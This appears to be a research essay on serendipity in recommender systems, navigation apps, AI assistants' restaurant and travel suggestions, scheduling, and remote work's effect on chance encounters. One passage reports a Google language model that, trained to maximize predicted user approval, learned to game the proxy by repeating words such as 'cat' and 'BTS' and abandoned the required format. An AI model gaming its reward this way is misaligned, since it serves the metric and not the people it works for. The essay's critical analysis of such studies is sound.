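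A test in which 5 per cent of users explore the whole catalogue also gives each video too few trial views to change which videos succeed. Each gets about a twentieth of the trial views it would get if everyone explored.

Su and colleagues solved both problems by splitting the videos as well as the users. They might assign 5 per cent of users and 5 per cent of videos to exploration, and equal shares to a control group. Users in each group see only that group's videos, so discoveries made in the exploration group can't affect the control group. All the videos by one creator go to the same group.

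The exploratory group had slots reserved for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive interactions, it was no longer eligible for those slots, and the researchers counted only its success after that point. This kept them from mistaking the extra exposure for popularity.

| Positive interactions after the help ended | Period | Increase in number of videos |
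|---|---|---|
| Over 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| Over 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| Over 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| Over 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| Over 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

Exploration evidently found future hits as well as videos with small audiences. The seven-day gap also widened during the test. Su and colleagues attribute this to creators in the exploratory group making more videos that attracted an audience.

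But viewers may not benefit when more videos succeed. To test whether they do, Su and colleagues withheld a random part of the catalogue from each user for four weeks. The system retrieved extra candidates so that it still had as many videos to rank. The researchers measured the number of satisfied daily users, which relies on a model that predicts answers to satisfaction surveys. That number fell, and the drop grew over the four weeks. The drop was roughly proportional to the reduction in the number of videos able to find an audience.

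This is a real advance in measurement, but shrinking the catalogue tests the value of exploration only indirectly. Withholding videos at random removes some of a person's favourites along with videos they would never have watched, so the fall doesn't show how much people would miss the particular videos that exploration uncovers. Su and colleagues also warn that the benefit of a larger catalogue may level off.

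Two of their other tests provide more direct evidence. In one, a six-week test that split only the users, the neural linear bandit increased the number of satisfied daily users, and people responded positively to 1.25 per cent more topics. An ordinary A/B test can therefore sometimes detect a benefit.

In the other test, the researchers trained one model on data from exploratory recommendations and another on data from ordinary ones, then had both make recommendations without exploring. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on exploratory data, and its advantage grew over three months. This suggests that exploration can improve recommendations even for people who aren't shown the exploratory ones.

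Gudmundsson and colleagues rejected splitting the catalogue for Pinterest because dividing several catalogues across search and recommendations would be too expensive. They also objected that a test on a fraction of the content can't accurately measure how users would respond to all of it, and that the smaller catalogue makes the service worse for everyone in the test.

Pinterest shows one group of users only content from before the test began. For the comparison group, it removes an equal amount of content at random, so that both groups have the same amount to choose from. The company found that the long-term benefits of fresh content outweighed the short-term drawbacks of exploring it. However, people may value fresh content, such as this year's kitchen designs, because it is current, even if nothing about it is surprising.

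### Language models that propose new interests

Bandits learn from what users have done on the platform. Language models can also use general knowledge, for example to predict that someone who likes photography and dogs might enjoy wildlife documentaries. Google has tested several systems in which a language model proposes a subject and a conventional recommender picks the videos.

*Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender that uses frames from the video a person has just watched. Google sorts videos into a tree of topics, from broad to narrow. A recommendation counts as serendipitous if it shares a broad topic with that video but falls in a different narrow one. For example, a video about foraging might follow one about baking bread. Past data showed that users were more satisfied with these recommendations than with ones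 from the same narrow topic, so the researchers trained the model on the most satisfying examples.

In a live test of more than 30 days, adding this system increased the number of people who used the platform for over ten minutes a day. That is encouraging, but the study defines serendipity by the current video rather than the person's history. If a keen forager watched a bread video and was then shown one about foraging, the second video could count as serendipitous. The study's live measure of novelty has a similar weakness because it counts videos that no other part of Google's recommender suggested, which may still be about a subject the viewer knows well.

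Another Google system is designed to make unfamiliar suggestions more appealing. In *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with a language model that proposed new topics. When they trained it to maximize predicted user approval, it learned to exploit this proxy by repeating words that scored well, such as "cat", "toys" and "BTS" (a Korean pop group). The share of its answers in the required format also fell from over 99 per cent to 2 per cent.

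They addressed this with two models. One generates about five times as many topics as the system needs, and the other selects those that people with similar interests have responded to best. Adding the second model raised the rate of positive viewing but slightly reduced novelty. The system still showed users a higher share of topics new to them than any other part of the recommender did.

The second model probably removes many bad suggestions, but it may also remove some of the best finds. If 5 per cent of photographers would be delighted by a video about boat-building and the rest would skip it, a model that relies on the group's average response will always choose a wildlife video instead.

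The newest of the three systems writes a short description of each person's interests, called a persona. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model summarized a person's existing interests from the titles of videos they had watched, then suggested three related but new interests for each existing one. On every request, the system randomly picked one existing interest and one new interest and retrieved videos for both.

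Over more than 30 days, the personas raised total watch time by 0.04 per cent, or about a second and a half for someone who watches for an hour. The number of topics people engaged with also rose by 0.04 per cent, and the number of people with several lasting interests by 0.03 per cent. These gains are statistically significant but tiny. They also don't show that exploration helped, because the same users received videos based on better descriptions of their existing interests. A larger model had produced more creative suggestions than the cheaper one used in the live test, so language models could probably do better.

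### Finds that never reach the screen

In the persona test, videos from exploratory interests got 40.91 per cent fewer impressions than videos from existing interests, but were 13.6 per cent more likely to be watched once shown. Wang, Huang and colleagues conclude that the ranking stage is poor at surfacing unfamiliar videos that people would like. If so, users miss some of the serendipity that the language model makes possible.

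That is plausible, since a ranking model has less evidence about a person's response to an unfamiliar subject. But the 13.6 per cent describes only the exploratory videos that survived the ranking. Suppose the ranking model predicts perfectly and shows every video with at least an 8 per cent chance of being watched:

| Source of video | Shown, 20% chance | Shown, 8% chance | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
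| Existing interests | 40 | 60 | 12.8% |
| Exploratory interests | 32 | 27 | 14.5% |

The exploratory interests get 41 per cent fewer impressions here, and their videos are about 13 per cent more likely to be watched, even though the ranking model has made no mistakes. The exploratory videos it rejected might all have had a 2 per cent chance of being watched, in which case showing more of them would annoy people. Choosing the interests at random doesn't remove this problem, because the model selects the videos afterwards. Google could test its explanation by showing a random sample of the rejected videos and measuring how many people watch them.

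Taobao ran a similar test on its video feed, and the result supports the sceptical reading. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, found that the ranking model overestimated clicks on videos from unfamiliar categories by 14.7 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for familiar ones. Adding random videos from unfamiliar categories to the candidates did not significantly increase the number of new categories people encountered.

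Pinterest had found the opposite bias, with ranking models that predicted too little engagement for fresh content. The two findings may be compatible. A model can underrate a new item because the item has no record of success, and can overrate a user's interest in an unfamiliar category because the prediction is based on people who do use that category. Google's exploratory interests are more like the second case, although its ranking model may behave differently from Taobao's.

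Fan and colleagues found a better source of candidates in videos that the ranking model had scored highly but that were left out for lack of room. They saved these for 30 days, kept the ones from categories the person hadn't seen recently, and ran them through the ranking model again. People encountered 3.47 per cent more new categories and watched 2.62 per cent more videos to the end. When videos were saved for only one day, the gain in new categories was 0.55 per cent and no longer significant. Evidently some good finds had narrowly missed being shown, and the system could recover them without a new model.

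### Exploration on shopping apps

*Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (Yong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Dewu, a Chinese shopping app with tens of millions of users. A language model reads a person's recent searches, infers the need behind each one, and suggests other things that might meet it. Someone who searches for hiking boots may want to spend more time outdoors, so the app might suggest binoculars.

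In a test on 10 per cent of users, new categories' share of the items shown rose by 4.62 per cent, and their share of clicks rose by 4.85 per cent. A category counted as new if the user's last 200 clicks included nothing from it. Viewing time rose by 0.15 per cent.

Dewu's other retrieval methods also seemed to find more items that were new to the user. These made up about 16 per cent of what the methods retrieved, compared with 14 per cent of what the control group saw. Yong and colleagues argue that people clicked on the new suggestions and the rest of the system then learned from those clicks. That could happen, but the figures are weak evidence that it did, because they seem to compare items retrieved in one group with items shown in the other.

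*Bursting Filter Bubble* (Xi, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes SERAL, a Taobao system in which a language model writes the title of a product that might pleasantly surprise the shopper. The researchers trained the model on examples judged by a stronger language model and by human annotators. Taobao prepares the suggestions in advance because the model is too slow to run while the page loads.

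In the live tests, an item counted as serendipitous if its category, brand or seller had not appeared in the person's last ten days of visits. This definition is loose enough that if a shopper bought the same cat litter every two months, each purchase could count as serendipitous.

| | Two-week test | Four-month test |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Earlier serendipity features | No serendipity features |
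| Share of items counted as serendipitous | +5.70 points | +17.36 points |
| Purchases of those items | +27.6% | +969.6% |
| All purchases | −0.71% | +0.98% |
| People who scrolled past 200 items | +0.14% | +3.04% |

The short test added a new model to a system that already promoted serendipitous items, while the long test compared a whole set of such features with none. The results could mean that serendipity reduces sales at first and increases them later, but they could equally mean that introducing it increased sales and adding more did not.

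Xi and colleagues treat the rise in heavy scrolling as an improvement in people's experience. It may be, but people also scroll past 200 items when they can't find a product they want.

### When more novelty stops helping

In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) define exploration saturation as the point at which more exploration no longer benefits a user. For example, one unfamiliar song in every ten might improve a listener's evening, while a second might add nothing and a fifth might make them close the app.

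One study tested four recommenders on past records from MovieLens and Last.fm. It grouped recommendation lists by variety, then measured how often the lists in each group contained the next item the person chose. On Last.fm, one recommender got steadily worse as variety increased, while another improved and then levelled off. The gains from variety levelled off earlier for people with short histories than for people with long ones.

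People probably differ in how much novelty they want, but this study is a poor guide to how much anyone wants. It relies on offline accuracy, which doesn't count new finds as successes. It also counts a user as saturated at the first increase in variety that doesn't improve accuracy. If the system predicts nothing correctly for someone at any level of variety, that person counts as saturated immediately. This will happen more often to people with short histories, even if they love surprises.

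Other evidence suggests that the benefits differ between users. *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026) tested user descriptions written by a language model. Compared with a simpler summary of each user's viewing, the descriptions improved predictions by 18.7 per cent for people classed as explorers. But they made predictions 30.7 per cent worse across all users, because about 82 per cent were not explorers.

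Google's results don't clearly show who benefits most. Casual users accounted for most of the extra satisfied watch time in the persona test. This seems to conflict with the idea that people with short histories tolerate less exploration, though these users may have benefited from the better account of their existing interests. In the test of the two-model system, more active users engaged with more topics. A company could settle this by randomly giving people different amounts of exploration for several months, then asking how they felt about it.

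### Whether serendipity has to pay

These companies mostly want to add serendipity only as long as engagement holds up. Xi and colleagues describe the goal as increasing the share of serendipitous items while maintaining clicks and revenue. Su and colleagues want more videos to reach an audience "without compromising user engagement too much". Pinterest set a strict limit on how much any new exploration feature could reduce engagement.

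Such rules allow some serendipity that brings no immediate gain. Taobao deployed SERAL even though total purchases were slightly lower in the two-week test. A company might also accept a loss this month because it expects users to stay longer. But under these rules it has little reason to keep a feature whose benefits fall mostly outside the app.

The companies could learn more about those benefits by asking users. Google surveyed thousands of people about its personas, and 71 per cent said they were strongly interested in more videos on the named topic. But those topics summarised what people already watched. The same survey could have asked a different group about the exploratory interests and whether those had led to anything.

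Published tests probably also make exploration look more profitable than it is. Company employees wrote or co-wrote the papers on all the live tests described here, usually to report a system that the company had adopted. A feature that delighted users but lost money would be much less likely to appear in such a paper.

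## Navigation apps and AI trip planners

What a traveller loses by following a planning tool depends on what they would have done without it. Pappalardo, Manley and colleagues (2023), in *Future Directions in Human Mobility Science*, report that pedestrians and drivers tend not to take optimal routes. Features of the city and the direction of the destination influence their choices, so two people making the same trip may see different streets. An app that gives both the fastest route removes some of that variation.

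### Traffic on fewer roads

*The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much variation would disappear. The study simulates the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome, using trips from the GPS records of private cars and routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. In each simulation, randomly chosen drivers follow one service's routes. The study raises their share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10 and repeats each level ten times with different drivers.

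The remaining drivers looked for the fastest route but misjudged travel times, because the simulator multiplied the time for each stretch of road by a random number between 1 and 5. If the ring road takes 14 minutes and the market street takes 16, and each is a single stretch, about 41 per cent of these unguided drivers would choose the market street, while an app would send all its users round the ring road. Real routes have many stretches, so the errors partly cancel out and fewer drivers would choose the slower route.

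Cornacchia and colleagues measured route diversity as the number of stretches of road that at least one car used. This number rose by about 1 per cent at most while few drivers used an app, then fell once adoption passed a threshold of roughly 25 to 50 per cent. The table shows the results at full adoption, given as ranges because they differed between services. The last two columns give the share of carbon dioxide emitted on major roads, which make up about 6 per cent of the network.

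| City | Fall in route diversity | Emissions on major roads, no apps | Emissions on major roads, full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | 18% | 36% |
| Milan | 4–7% | 10% | 26% |
| Rome | 10–14% | 26% | 34% |

Competition between apps would probably not help much. On average, about three quarters of one service's route overlapped with another's, and simulations in which drivers used different services gave similar results.

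The size of the fall depends on how drivers behave without an app. Cornacchia and colleagues got consistent results with smaller and larger random errors, but such errors are a poor model of habit. A commuter who takes the same main road every day, with or without an app, loses nothing by using one.

The study also measures traffic, not encounters. A driver on a back street might notice a new bakery but probably won't stop during rush hour, and people on foot may find the same street more pleasant to linger on once the cars have gone. A 14 per cent fall in the number of roads used is therefore weak evidence of how many chance finds people lose.

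Walkers have more opportunity to stop. *Describing Explored Places through OpenStreetMap Data* (Schade, Savino et al., 2025) studied 39 people who used an app that revealed its map only as they explored. Over 455 days, they uncovered 106.5 square kilometres, mostly in Germany. They often visited offices, schools, shops and tourist sights, and the mix of places differed from that along the shortest paths. They visited parks less often than shops, although designers of alternative routes usually favour greenery.

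This is some evidence that shortest paths miss places people would go to by choice. But frequent visits to offices and schools may only mean that people worked or studied there. The app also rewarded exploration, and half of the participants were 24 or younger, so other people might wander much less.

### Routes chosen for beauty, quiet or happiness

A planner can aim for something other than speed if its designers can measure it. In *The Shortest Path to Happiness*, Quercia, Schifanella and Aiello (2014) measured how beautiful, quiet and happy places in central London seemed to people, dividing the area into 532 squares, each 200 metres across. About 3,300 people used a website that showed them two street scenes and asked which was more beautiful, quieter or happier. Each location's score for each quality came from the share of votes its pictures won. The beauty scores are the most reliable,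 because a typical picture had 171 votes on beauty but only 12 on quiet and 16 on happiness.

The researchers converted the scores with a cubic curve, so a location with half the top score got only an eighth of the top value. The method then finds a route in four steps:

1. It lists the possible paths between two points, starting with the shortest.
2. It calculates the average rank of the locations along each path, for beauty, say.
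3. It works down the list, remembering the best path so far, and stops when looking at more paths brings less improvement per path than the search has brought on average.
4. It recommends the best path it has found.

Suppose the locations on the shortest path have an average rank of 250, and those on one of the 50 shortest paths have an average rank of 150. The search has improved the average rank by two positions per path examined. If the next 500 paths would improve it by only five more positions in total, continuing isn't worthwhile. Because the search starts with the shortest paths, stopping early also keeps the walk short.

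Quercia and colleagues tested the method on 190 trips between London landmarks. The routes chosen for beauty scored 30 per cent higher on beauty than the shortest ones, and the gains were 26 per cent for quiet and 30 per cent for happiness. The routes were 12 per cent longer on average, which adds about seven and a half minutes to an hour's walk. Short trips needed proportionally larger detours, about 40 per cent for a one-kilometre walk.

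Thirty Londoners then compared routes from Euston Square to Tate Modern without knowing which was which. They rated how well each route suited three situations, such as cheering up a friend. On a scale from 0 to 4, the shortest route got median ratings between 1 and 2, while the happy route got up to 3. The quiet route got 3 for quiet, compared with 1 for the shortest route.

These ratings are encouraging, but people gave them while looking at maps on a web page. None of them thought the pleasant routes would take longer, though they might have if they had walked the routes. They also judged only one trip. In a similar test in Boston, 54 people favoured a beautiful route by 3 to 1, but the researchers had picked the trip for which their method improved beauty most.

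For Boston, the researchers estimated beauty from Flickr photographs instead of votes. Their formula raised a location's score for many photographs and positive words in the tags, and lowered it for negative words. It explained 31 per cent of the variation in London's beauty votes. Using photographs makes the method much easier to extend to other cities, but it also favours places that many people have already photographed.

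A pleasant route may not be serendipitous. A quiet route avoids crowds, including many people a walker might run into. Quercia and colleagues found that Londoners disagreed about Charlotte Street, which some loved for its cafés and shops and others thought too busy. The method also gives everyone making the same trip the same beautiful route. If most walkers used it, they could crowd a few pretty streets, much as drivers crowd main roads.

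Schade and colleagues describe newer tools that estimate greenery or walkability from images, avoid high-crime areas, account for street lighting, or prefer roads the user already knows. A safe route may let someone walk who would otherwise take a taxi, but a preference for familiar roads works against discovery. Schade and colleagues also complain that developers have often chosen the criteria themselves instead of learning them from people's journeys. An older app called Serendipitor encouraged discovery more directly by helping people make detours.

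### Who crosses paths

Location data from phones show how a city's layout affects chance encounters between people. In *Human mobility networks reveal increased segregation in large cities*, Nilforoshan, Looi and colleagues (2022) analyzed 1.6 billion occasions when two people came near each other, among 9.6 million people in the United States. They estimated each person's economic status from the rental value of their home, and measured segregation as the correlation between a person's status and the average status of everyone they crossed paths with. The correlation is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if one perfectly predicts the other.

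Segregation was 67 per cent higher in the ten largest metropolitan areas than in areas with fewer than 100,000 people, despite big cities' reputation for mixing people. Nilforoshan and colleagues attribute this to greater choice. The average resident of the largest areas had 22 times as many restaurants within 10 kilometres, and those restaurants differed more in the status of their customers. Having hundreds of restaurants nearby lets people choose one full of customers like themselves, which is hard in a town where most people share the same two.

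The location of popular places also mattered. Segregation was 53 per cent lower in the ten areas whose shopping centres were best placed between richer and poorer neighbourhoods than in the ten where they were worst placed.

In *Urban transport systems shape experiences of social segregation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used data from 11 million phone users in Beijing to estimate the probability that people from four income groups would be near each other while travelling. They scored each mode of transport, with a higher score meaning a more even mix. Rail scored 0.91, buses 0.73, private cars 0.71, and walking and cycling 0.49. Mixing peaked around midday and was lower during the commute, when people from similar neighbourhoods travel to similar jobs.

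Being near someone is a very loose kind of encounter. Yang and colleagues counted walkers, cyclists and drivers as near each other if they were in the same square kilometre during the same hour. Rail passengers share a vehicle or platform but may never notice each other. Walking produced the least mixing between income groups, but walkers can stop to talk or go into a shop much more easily than passengers can.

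Neither study isolates the effect of apps, because neither compared people who used them with similar people who did not. An app that matches people to restaurants might increase the sorting that Nilforoshan and colleagues found, or it might send people to parts of town they had never considered. A route planner that suggests the train instead of the car might bring someone near a wider range of people.

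### Restaurants that AI assistants leave out

AI assistants often pick the destination as well as the route. In the largest audit, *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) sent five models nearly one million requests for restaurants. The requests covered 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Each asked for ten places on behalf of one of 320 invented people, who differed in age, income, sex and whether they lived nearby.

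On average, 94.2 per cent of the restaurants and cafés within 5 kilometres never appeared in a model's answers. This is partly because 320 lists of ten can include at most 3,200 places, and a busy area may have thousands. The invented people also didn't mention their tastes, so real requests would probably bring up more places. Newer models did somewhat better but still left out over 90 per cent. Giving one of them web search didn't help, and it reduced coverage in three cities.

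In the more informative second experiment, the researchers gave each model a list of 100 real places in the area and asked it to choose ten for each person. Of these places, 41.5 per cent never appeared on any of a model's 320 lists, whereas random choice would have included almost all of them. All five models left out the same 18.8 per cent of places, compared with 2 per cent if their omissions had been independent, so a user who switched models would often miss the same places.

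Chen and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the models neglect places even with complete information. The lists contained only names and addresses, and a noodle shop's name and address give a model little basis for recommending it. Adding menus and reviews might reduce the neglect considerably.

Places with many Yelp reviews were more likely to appear, and appearing was about 14 times as strongly linked to the number of reviews as to the star rating. An overlooked restaurant could get fewer visitors and reviews, and so become even less likely to appear in later answers. Chen and colleagues did not test for this feedback loop, though simulations of venue recommenders have produced a similar one.

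*Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) found much the same pattern in assistants that search the web. The audit asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 96 questions about where to eat and drink in two areas of Bali, repeating them over a week. It then compared the answers with a list of all 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in those areas on Google Maps. The assistants never recommended 85.6 per cent of these places, and left out 72.6 per cent of those with at least 50 ratings. If the same 9,791 recommendations had been spread at random, only about 13 per cent of places would never have been recommended.

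Some concentration is desirable, because random recommendations would serve a vegan or a family with small children badly. But the assistants seem to have selected partly for online presence. After accounting for other factors, a place with its own website had nearly twice the odds of being recommended. A higher star rating made no detectable difference to those odds, though ratings did help predict which place an assistant named first. Norly, which funded and ran the study, discloses a commercial interest.

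The most recommended café received only 1.9 per cent of the assistants' recommendations, and each assistant's answers to the same question varied from one attempt to the next. Pitenin measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of places they shared by the number that appeared in either. Two lists of five with two places in common would score 0.25, and the averages ranged from 0.22 for Claude to 0.45 for Gemini. Users can therefore easily find different places by asking again, although most of the new names will come from the same well-documented minority.

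The assistants look more adventurous when compared with people's current habits. Chen and colleagues simulated replacing 10 per cent of people's current dining choices with AI suggestions. Visits moved from chains to independent restaurants, which gained about $14,000 each per year, while each McDonald's lost about $42,000. For someone who usually eats at McDonald's, even a much-reviewed independent restaurant could be a discovery. But the simulation assumes that people would use an assistant for every kind of meal, and someone who wants a quick burger on the way to work is unlikely to ask for advice.

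Assistants can also narrow the choice by guessing what kind of person is asking. The models recommended places to invented people, and a typical purchase cost more than twice as much at the places recommended to the richest as at those recommended to the poorest. When everyone stated the same generous budget, the gap was still about $13. A rich person who would love a cheap noodle counter is therefore less likely to hear about it from an assistant.

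### Famous cities and less famous ones

Audits of holiday suggestions give a more mixed picture. *Destination (Un)Known* (Andreev, Kosmas and colleagues, 2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to suggest destinations for 216 invented travellers. Half of ChatGPT's cities and 57.9 per cent of DeepSeek's were not on a list of the world's top 100 city destinations. When a traveller asked for more ideas, on average over 91 per cent of the countries in the new list were different.

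Those figures count against the idea that assistants only ever suggest the same few capitals, but they don't show that the suggestions were obscure. The examples of less mainstream places include Tuscany, Cape Town and Reykjavik, which most keen travellers have heard of. The follow-up request also told the model to leave out its first suggestion, which steered it towards other places.

*SynthTRIPs* (2025) tested more directly whether a model can avoid famous places when asked. The model chose from a fixed set of 200 cities, and 79 per cent of its recommendations were highly popular ones. When the request specifically asked for less popular cities, the figure was still 77 per cent. The model suggested Prague and Budapest for one such request, although Ioannina in Greece would have fitted. Models have improved a great deal since then and may now follow such requests better.

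Two smaller audits also found that recommendations were concentrated in certain places. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 280 answers to requests such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" and found that some regions appeared only through a few specific cities. *Understanding How AI Chatbots Act as Gatekeepers When Recommending Destinations* (Carmack, 2026) found that 88.9 per cent of the destinations in 135 answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were in high-income countries. Japan, New Zealand, Italy, Portugal and Iceland came up especially often. Travellers can still find plenty of surprises in a rich country, so this is better evidence of uneven coverage than of less surprising trips.

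### Going further than before

Defenders of these tools reply that many people would stay close to home without them. USC Dornsife's *Yes, GPS apps make you worse at navigating* accepts that people who rely on guided navigation remember routes less well and pay less attention to their surroundings, but argues that the apps can also make new places accessible.

There is some evidence that GPS encourages older drivers to explore. Scimex's *GPS technology is helping older adults to be more adventurous* (2025) describes a survey by Sol Morrissey and colleagues of 895 drivers in the United Kingdom, with an average age of 71. Among those who were poor at finding their way, GPS users reported driving more often and further than non-users. This may be because people who make many long trips have more reason to use GPS. The survey also measured how much people drove, which doesn't show whether they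 went anywhere new.

Still, the reply is plausible for people who worry about getting lost. If they would otherwise stay at home, even taking the fastest road to an unfamiliar town gives them a better chance of discovering something. Navigation apps could therefore lead people to visit more places, though by a narrower range of streets. A nervous driver may gain a lot from this, but a confident walker who already knows the city has less to gain and may stop using the side streets.

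The reply is mostly untested for AI assistants, because the audits examined suggestions but didn't track where people went. People in the Belgian city survey said they followed up suggestions more often when services pleasantly surprised them. But a cautious traveller may also need practical help, and Carmack found that only 7.4 per cent of the answers estimated a budget and 0.7 per cent mentioned visa requirements. The traveller can ask about both, but only if the assistant has suggested the place.

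## Scheduling, remote work and chance meetings

When scheduling software removes a gap between two appointments, people lose something only if they would have enjoyed the free time or met someone worth meeting during it. Psychologists have tested how people feel about unscheduled leisure and about talking to strangers. Other researchers have tracked working relationships after chance contact disappeared or increased. None of these studies tested scheduling software, so they offer only indirect evidence.

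### Leisure with a set time

People seem to look forward to leisure less when it has an exact time. *The Calendar Mindset* (Tonietto and Malkoc, 2016) reports 13 studies of scheduled leisure, most of which asked people to imagine an outing. In one, 163 students imagined getting frozen yogurt with a friend and rated how much they looked forward to it. The average rating was 4.92 if they had arranged it the day before for 4 p.m., 5.28 if they had agreed to go at some point in a gap of a few hours, and 5.42 if they ran into the friend and went straight away.

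The difference between the rough plan and no plan was not statistically significant. Tonietto and Malkoc conclude that fixed times make leisure less appealing, and that spontaneity does not add to its appeal. They argue that a set time makes leisure feel like work. In support of this, scheduling made people less keen on test-driving a car but did not change how they felt about going to a car wash, which already felt like a chore. These results give planners a reason to avoid exact times, but they don't show that people value surprise.

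Tonietto and Malkoc also tested real coffee breaks by giving 148 students studying for finals a ticket for free coffee and a cookie. Some students chose an exact time, such as 6.45 p.m., while the others could come at any time in a two-hour window. Students with an exact time rated the break 6.48 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.57 for the others. But 49 per cent of the students with an exact time turned up, compared with 26 per cent of the others.

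The difference in turnout could explain the whole gap in enjoyment. Suppose 26 per cent of the students in each group were keen enough to come without an appointment, and their enjoyment averaged 7.57 in both groups. The average for the group with appointments would still fall to 6.48 if the extra students, who came because they had an appointment, averaged about 5.3. Tonietto and Malkoc checked that both groups had studied for about five hours before the break, but did not measure how much each student wanted one.

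In another experiment, 160 online workers picked an entertaining video. Those who watched it immediately rated their enjoyment 5.83 out of 7, while those who chose a time over the next couple of days rated it 5.43. Dropouts probably narrowed this gap, since the 14 of 97 people who left the scheduled group may have been the least keen. However, the scheduled group also had to wait and come back, which might itself have reduced their enjoyment.

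Together, the experiments make it plausible that setting an exact time for an activity makes it slightly less enjoyable. A scheduler could reduce this effect by suggesting coffee "some time between three and five", although fewer people might then take the break. Tonietto and Malkoc caution against applying their results to longer outings. A visitor to a city with many sights may enjoy each one slightly less on a schedule but have a better day by seeing more of them.

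Appointments also affect how people use the free time before them. WashU's *Time is not on your side* (2018) describes research by Tonietto, Malkoc and Stephen Nowlis in which people with an upcoming appointment felt they had less time than they did. They got less done and were less likely to start longer tasks, even when they had time to finish them. If this applies to conversations too, people may cut short an interesting chat because they have a meeting an hour later.

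Leaving time unscheduled does not guarantee that anything unexpected will happen. According to NJBIZ (2026), people in Tonietto's newer research said they would use unexpectedly free time to catch up on work, take a break or run an errand. Answering emails probably won't lead to a chance meeting, though running an errand might.

### Talking to strangers

Efficiency can also remove small conversations. Sandstrom and Dunn (2014), in *Is Efficiency Overrated?*, told some customers to smile at a barista, make eye contact and chat briefly, and told others to be as efficient as possible. The customers who chatted were in a better mood, apparently in part because they felt a greater sense of belonging. Michigan Public (2023) reports that the researcher who collected the answers did not know which instructions each customer had received. This reduced the risk that the researcher would influence the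 answers, but the customers knew what they had done and may have guessed the purpose.

Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder tested longer conversations on trains and buses around Chicago in 2014. They randomly assigned commuters to talk to a stranger, keep to themselves or do what they normally did. The commuters who talked had the most pleasant journeys, although other commuters predicted that talking would be less pleasant than either alternative.

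In *Hello, stranger?*, Schroeder, Lyons and Epley repeated the experiment with 383 commuters travelling into or out of London. The commuters rated their mood and the journey before and after travelling, on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant the same as normal.

| Instruction | Expected | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to a fellow passenger | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Sit alone with your thoughts | 0.40 | 0.35 |
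| Do what you normally do | 0.19 | 0.41 |

Talking again made the journey more pleasant, by about half a standard deviation, and people did not report getting less done. This result is fairly robust, since the analysis included the 22 per cent of the talking group who never spoke to anyone. But the Londoners correctly expected talking to be the most pleasant option and only slightly underestimated how pleasant it would be.

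Schroeder and colleagues noticed that they had accidentally changed the wording. The Chicago commuters had imagined trying to talk to someone, while the Londoners had imagined succeeding. In a second London study, 148 commuters' predictions averaged 0.48 when they imagined trying and 1.00 when they imagined succeeding. People therefore seem to worry more about starting a conversation than about having one.

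That worry may be exaggerated. Chicago Booth's *Nicholas Epley Partners With BBC to Replicate Groundbreaking Study* reports that the earlier participants expected about 40 per cent of strangers to be willing to talk, yet everyone they approached was. But the participants chose whom to approach and probably avoided people wearing headphones or typing. In London, most people who failed to start a conversation said they had trouble finding someone to talk to.

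The British Psychological Society adds that commuters who travel together every day may avoid talking for fear of getting stuck with the same person, which a single experimental journey can't test. Researchers also asked for all the conversations, so the studies show that people can enjoy talking to strangers but not how often they would do it by chance.

Only 14 per cent of the Londoners in the main experiment said they regularly talked to other commuters. Sharing a train carriage evidently leads to few conversations, so a planner that puts people in the same place removes only one obstacle to their talking.

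### When everyone works from home

Chance contact at work nearly vanished for many people when offices closed in the spring of 2020. Researchers were particularly interested in what happened to weak ties, the relationships between people who interact only occasionally. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that weak ties are more likely to bring new information, because close colleagues often know the same things.

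*The Effects of Remote Work* (Holtz, 2021) summarizes a study of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States that Holtz carried out with Longqi Yang and others. The study covered emails, calendars, messages and calls from December 2019 to June 2020. Some employees had already worked from home before the pandemic, so the researchers used changes in their behaviour to estimate the effects of everything else that happened that spring. If the number of business groups that an office worker dealt with fell from 10 to 8, for example, while the number for someone already at home fell from 10 to 9, the move home would account for one of the office worker's two lost groups and the pandemic's other effects for the other.

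The real calculation also separated the effect of working from home oneself from the effect of having colleagues who did. Communications of the ACM's *The Future of Information Work*, an article by the researchers, gives the main results:

| Measure | Change caused by remote work |
|---|---|
| Number of other business groups a person was connected to | −7% |
| Share of collaboration time spent on connections across groups | −26% |
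| Number of ties that bridged separate working groups | −9% |
| Share of collaboration time spent on those bridging ties | −41% |
| Share of collaboration time spent on weak ties | −32% |

People kept most of their contacts in other parts of the company but spent much less of their time with them. They also added and dropped fewer contacts each month. The method assumes that the pandemic's other effects were the same for both groups, which may not be quite right. For example, people who already worked at home probably had a desk and a routine there.

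The records also leave out conversations by the coffee machine, so the researchers could measure changes in relationships that such conversations may have helped start or maintain, but not how many chance encounters people lost.

In *The effect of co-location on human communication networks*, Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of chance encounters by considering the distance between people's offices. They studied 18 months of emails among 2,834 MIT faculty members and postdocs. They counted a link between two people as a weak tie if they had no contacts in common.

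When MIT halted in-person research on 23 March 2020, the number of weak ties fell by 6.2 per cent. The number of new weak ties each weekday fell by 38.7 per cent, from about 98 to 60. Carmody and colleagues used weekend emails to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and put the total loss by July 2021 at roughly 5,000 weak ties, or nearly two per person.

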